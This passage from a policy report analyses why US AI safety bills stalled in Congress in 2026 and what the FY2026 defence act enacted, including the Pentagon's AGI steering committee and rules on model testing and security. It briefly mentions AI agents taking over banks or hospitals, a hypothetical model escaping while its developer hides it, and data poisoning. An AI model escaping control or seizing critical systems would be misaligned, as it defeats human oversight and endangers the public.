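Grassley's persistence is less conspicuous, but it may be better evidence of substantive interest. His whistleblower bill deals with employment contracts and retaliation, which rarely make the news, so a senator looking for attention had better subjects available. Grassley was still pressing for the bill 16 months after he introduced it.

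Detailed drafting also suggests intent, though less strongly than it might seem, because Congress employs lawyers to draft bills for any member who asks. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill includes provisions that probably came from someone thinking about how the programme would run. For instance, it would require the Energy Department, where feasible, to arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations of models.

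The FRONTIER Act is stronger evidence of substantive interest, because some of its provisions lost its sponsors support. Obernolte accepted emergency powers that the White House had not asked for, and Trahan accepted limits on state laws. Members who wanted only applause would have avoided concessions they had to explain to their own side. Obernolte's office also promoted the bill to industry, promising developers "clear rules of the road". Trahan began to withdraw her concession after Democrats won the House, so she may have been less committed to the bargain than to the subject.

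### Rival bills and sincere disagreement

Members may write rival bills because they care about the content of a law, as well as to have a bill to announce. Warner is the clearest example of a member who cares about content. He told Reuters on 16 September that Congress should pass safety standards by the end of the year, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'* (2026). He called talk of human extinction "over the top" and worried instead about groups of AI agents taking over a bank, a water system or a hospital.

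He nevertheless declined to endorse the Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft as a first step. He thought it was well-intentioned but too focused on reporting incidents after they happened, and said, "We can't wait to have an incident." Thirteen days later he asked the Senate to pass his own bill, which would give the government access to models before release.

Warner had a real objection to how much a model would be checked before release, the same issue that divided the negotiators. If he had wanted only to appear bipartisan, he could have joined the talks and signed the result. But the draft was still changing, and Reuters had reported that it might include government testing, which would have met some of his concern. He might have got more by pressing for that testing inside the talks than by offering a bill with no Republican sponsor.

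Warner's case shows that sincere interest can leave as many stalled bills as posturing does. Someone who believes weak rules would be worse than none, because they would displace state laws or let Congress move on, will vote against a compromise that a less committed colleague would accept. The number of AI bills is therefore poor evidence of how much members cared.

The Future of AI Innovation Act is a useful check on the argument about effort. Cantwell, Blackburn, Hickenlooper and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, reintroduced it in this Congress, and all four sit on the Commerce Committee. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*, the bill would give CAISI, the government's AI testing office, legal authority to develop voluntary guidance and standards. It would also set up test sites that could use the Energy Department's national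 laboratories. A software industry association and safety groups supported it, and the committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024.

The bill therefore had well-placed sponsors, a modest aim and a history of support, but as of 4 December 2026 it was also not known to have become law. A lack of serious sponsors probably doesn't explain why it stalled, and whatever stopped it may also have stopped bills with less well-placed sponsors.

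Members outside this group were often open about their reluctance. Representative Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, told Reuters that voters wanted guardrails but that working them out would take a lot of time, and added, "I'm for limited government." Roger Williams, a Texas Republican, wanted to let the private sector compete first.

The evidence fits a small group of members who wanted a law and a much larger number who hadn't committed themselves. Symbolic interest helps explain why so many proposals appeared in September 2026 and why some had no chance of passing, but it doesn't explain why Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune failed to agree.

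### Counting AI bills

With a reliable count of AI bills, one could check whether catastrophic-risk bills did worse than the rest. No known study of this Congress gives such a count and explains its method. Bullis reported only a rough figure, "dozens." Steptoe's tracker is useful for following individual bills, but it does not analyze why they succeed. Its February 2026 edition includes a bill on federal officials' use of AI-generated content and another on scams, so a success rate calculated from it would be a poor measure of how bills on frontier models fared.

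Any count would depend on what qualifies as an AI bill. Including every bill that mentions AI would bring in large spending and defence bills, but including only bills mainly about AI would miss most of what Congress enacted on the subject. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 defence act alone, which would together count as one law.

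### What did become law

The most relevant of those provisions is Section 1535, enacted on 18 December 2025, which requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, the committee must write a policy for evaluating and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). The act doesn't define AGI, but Lawfare, a site on national security law, describes it as AI that could automate most jobs requiring human thought.

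The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, lead the committee. They must also propose safeguards that keep people in charge of military decisions as far as practical, assess whether commanders could override an AI system, and study what adversaries might do with AGI. Their report is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on 31 December 2027.

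This provision began as a separate bill, S. 2604, which a senator introduced on 31 July 2025 to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* links the bill to the defence act. Within five months Congress had enacted a version under a less striking name. A proposal about AGI could therefore move quickly when it applied only to the Pentagon and was added to a bill that Congress was going to pass anyway.

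Section 1535 requires nothing of AI developers, so it is not a catastrophic-risk law in the sense used here. A company could build a dangerous model, skip every test and hide the model's escape without violating the section.

The committee may accomplish little, even as a planning exercise. Basumallik and colleagues warn that such committees sometimes do more to send a signal from Congress than to prompt action. Congress gave this one no staff or budget of its own and required only one meeting every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due. The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, but as of 30 June no public document showed whether it had done so.

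In at least one sign of follow-up, Banks wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in March, asking for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. Few voters would have noticed his letter or the provision, which sat in a very long act. Section 1535 may have been a signal, but it was aimed at the Pentagon, so it is a poor example of Mayhew's position-taking.

Two other sections come closer to regulating AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists both.

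Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to write a common framework for assessing the AI models it uses, including testing procedures and security requirements. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, Americans for Responsible Innovation counts both this requirement and the steering committee as successes, and claims to have helped Section 1533 survive the final negotiations. The testing duty is real, but it falls on the Pentagon as the buyer. The Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, which exclude those with fewer than 500 users a year in the department and those still in research. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users.

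Under Section 1513, frontier developers that sell to the military could have to protect their systems better. The section requires the Pentagon to write security standards against threats such as insiders, tampering and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model. The Pentagon must then apply those standards to contractors that develop or host AI, through its contracting rules or something similar.

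This would address one catastrophic risk, the theft or sabotage of a powerful model, but a company could avoid the duty by not selling to the Pentagon. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, and in January 2026 Hegseth wrote in an AI strategy memo that "speed wins".

Congress may go further in the same direction in the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The versions that the House and Senate committees approved both include provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Pentagon, according to Basumallik and colleagues. Members of both parties could accept a reporting duty for the military but had not agreed to impose one on the companies that build the models.
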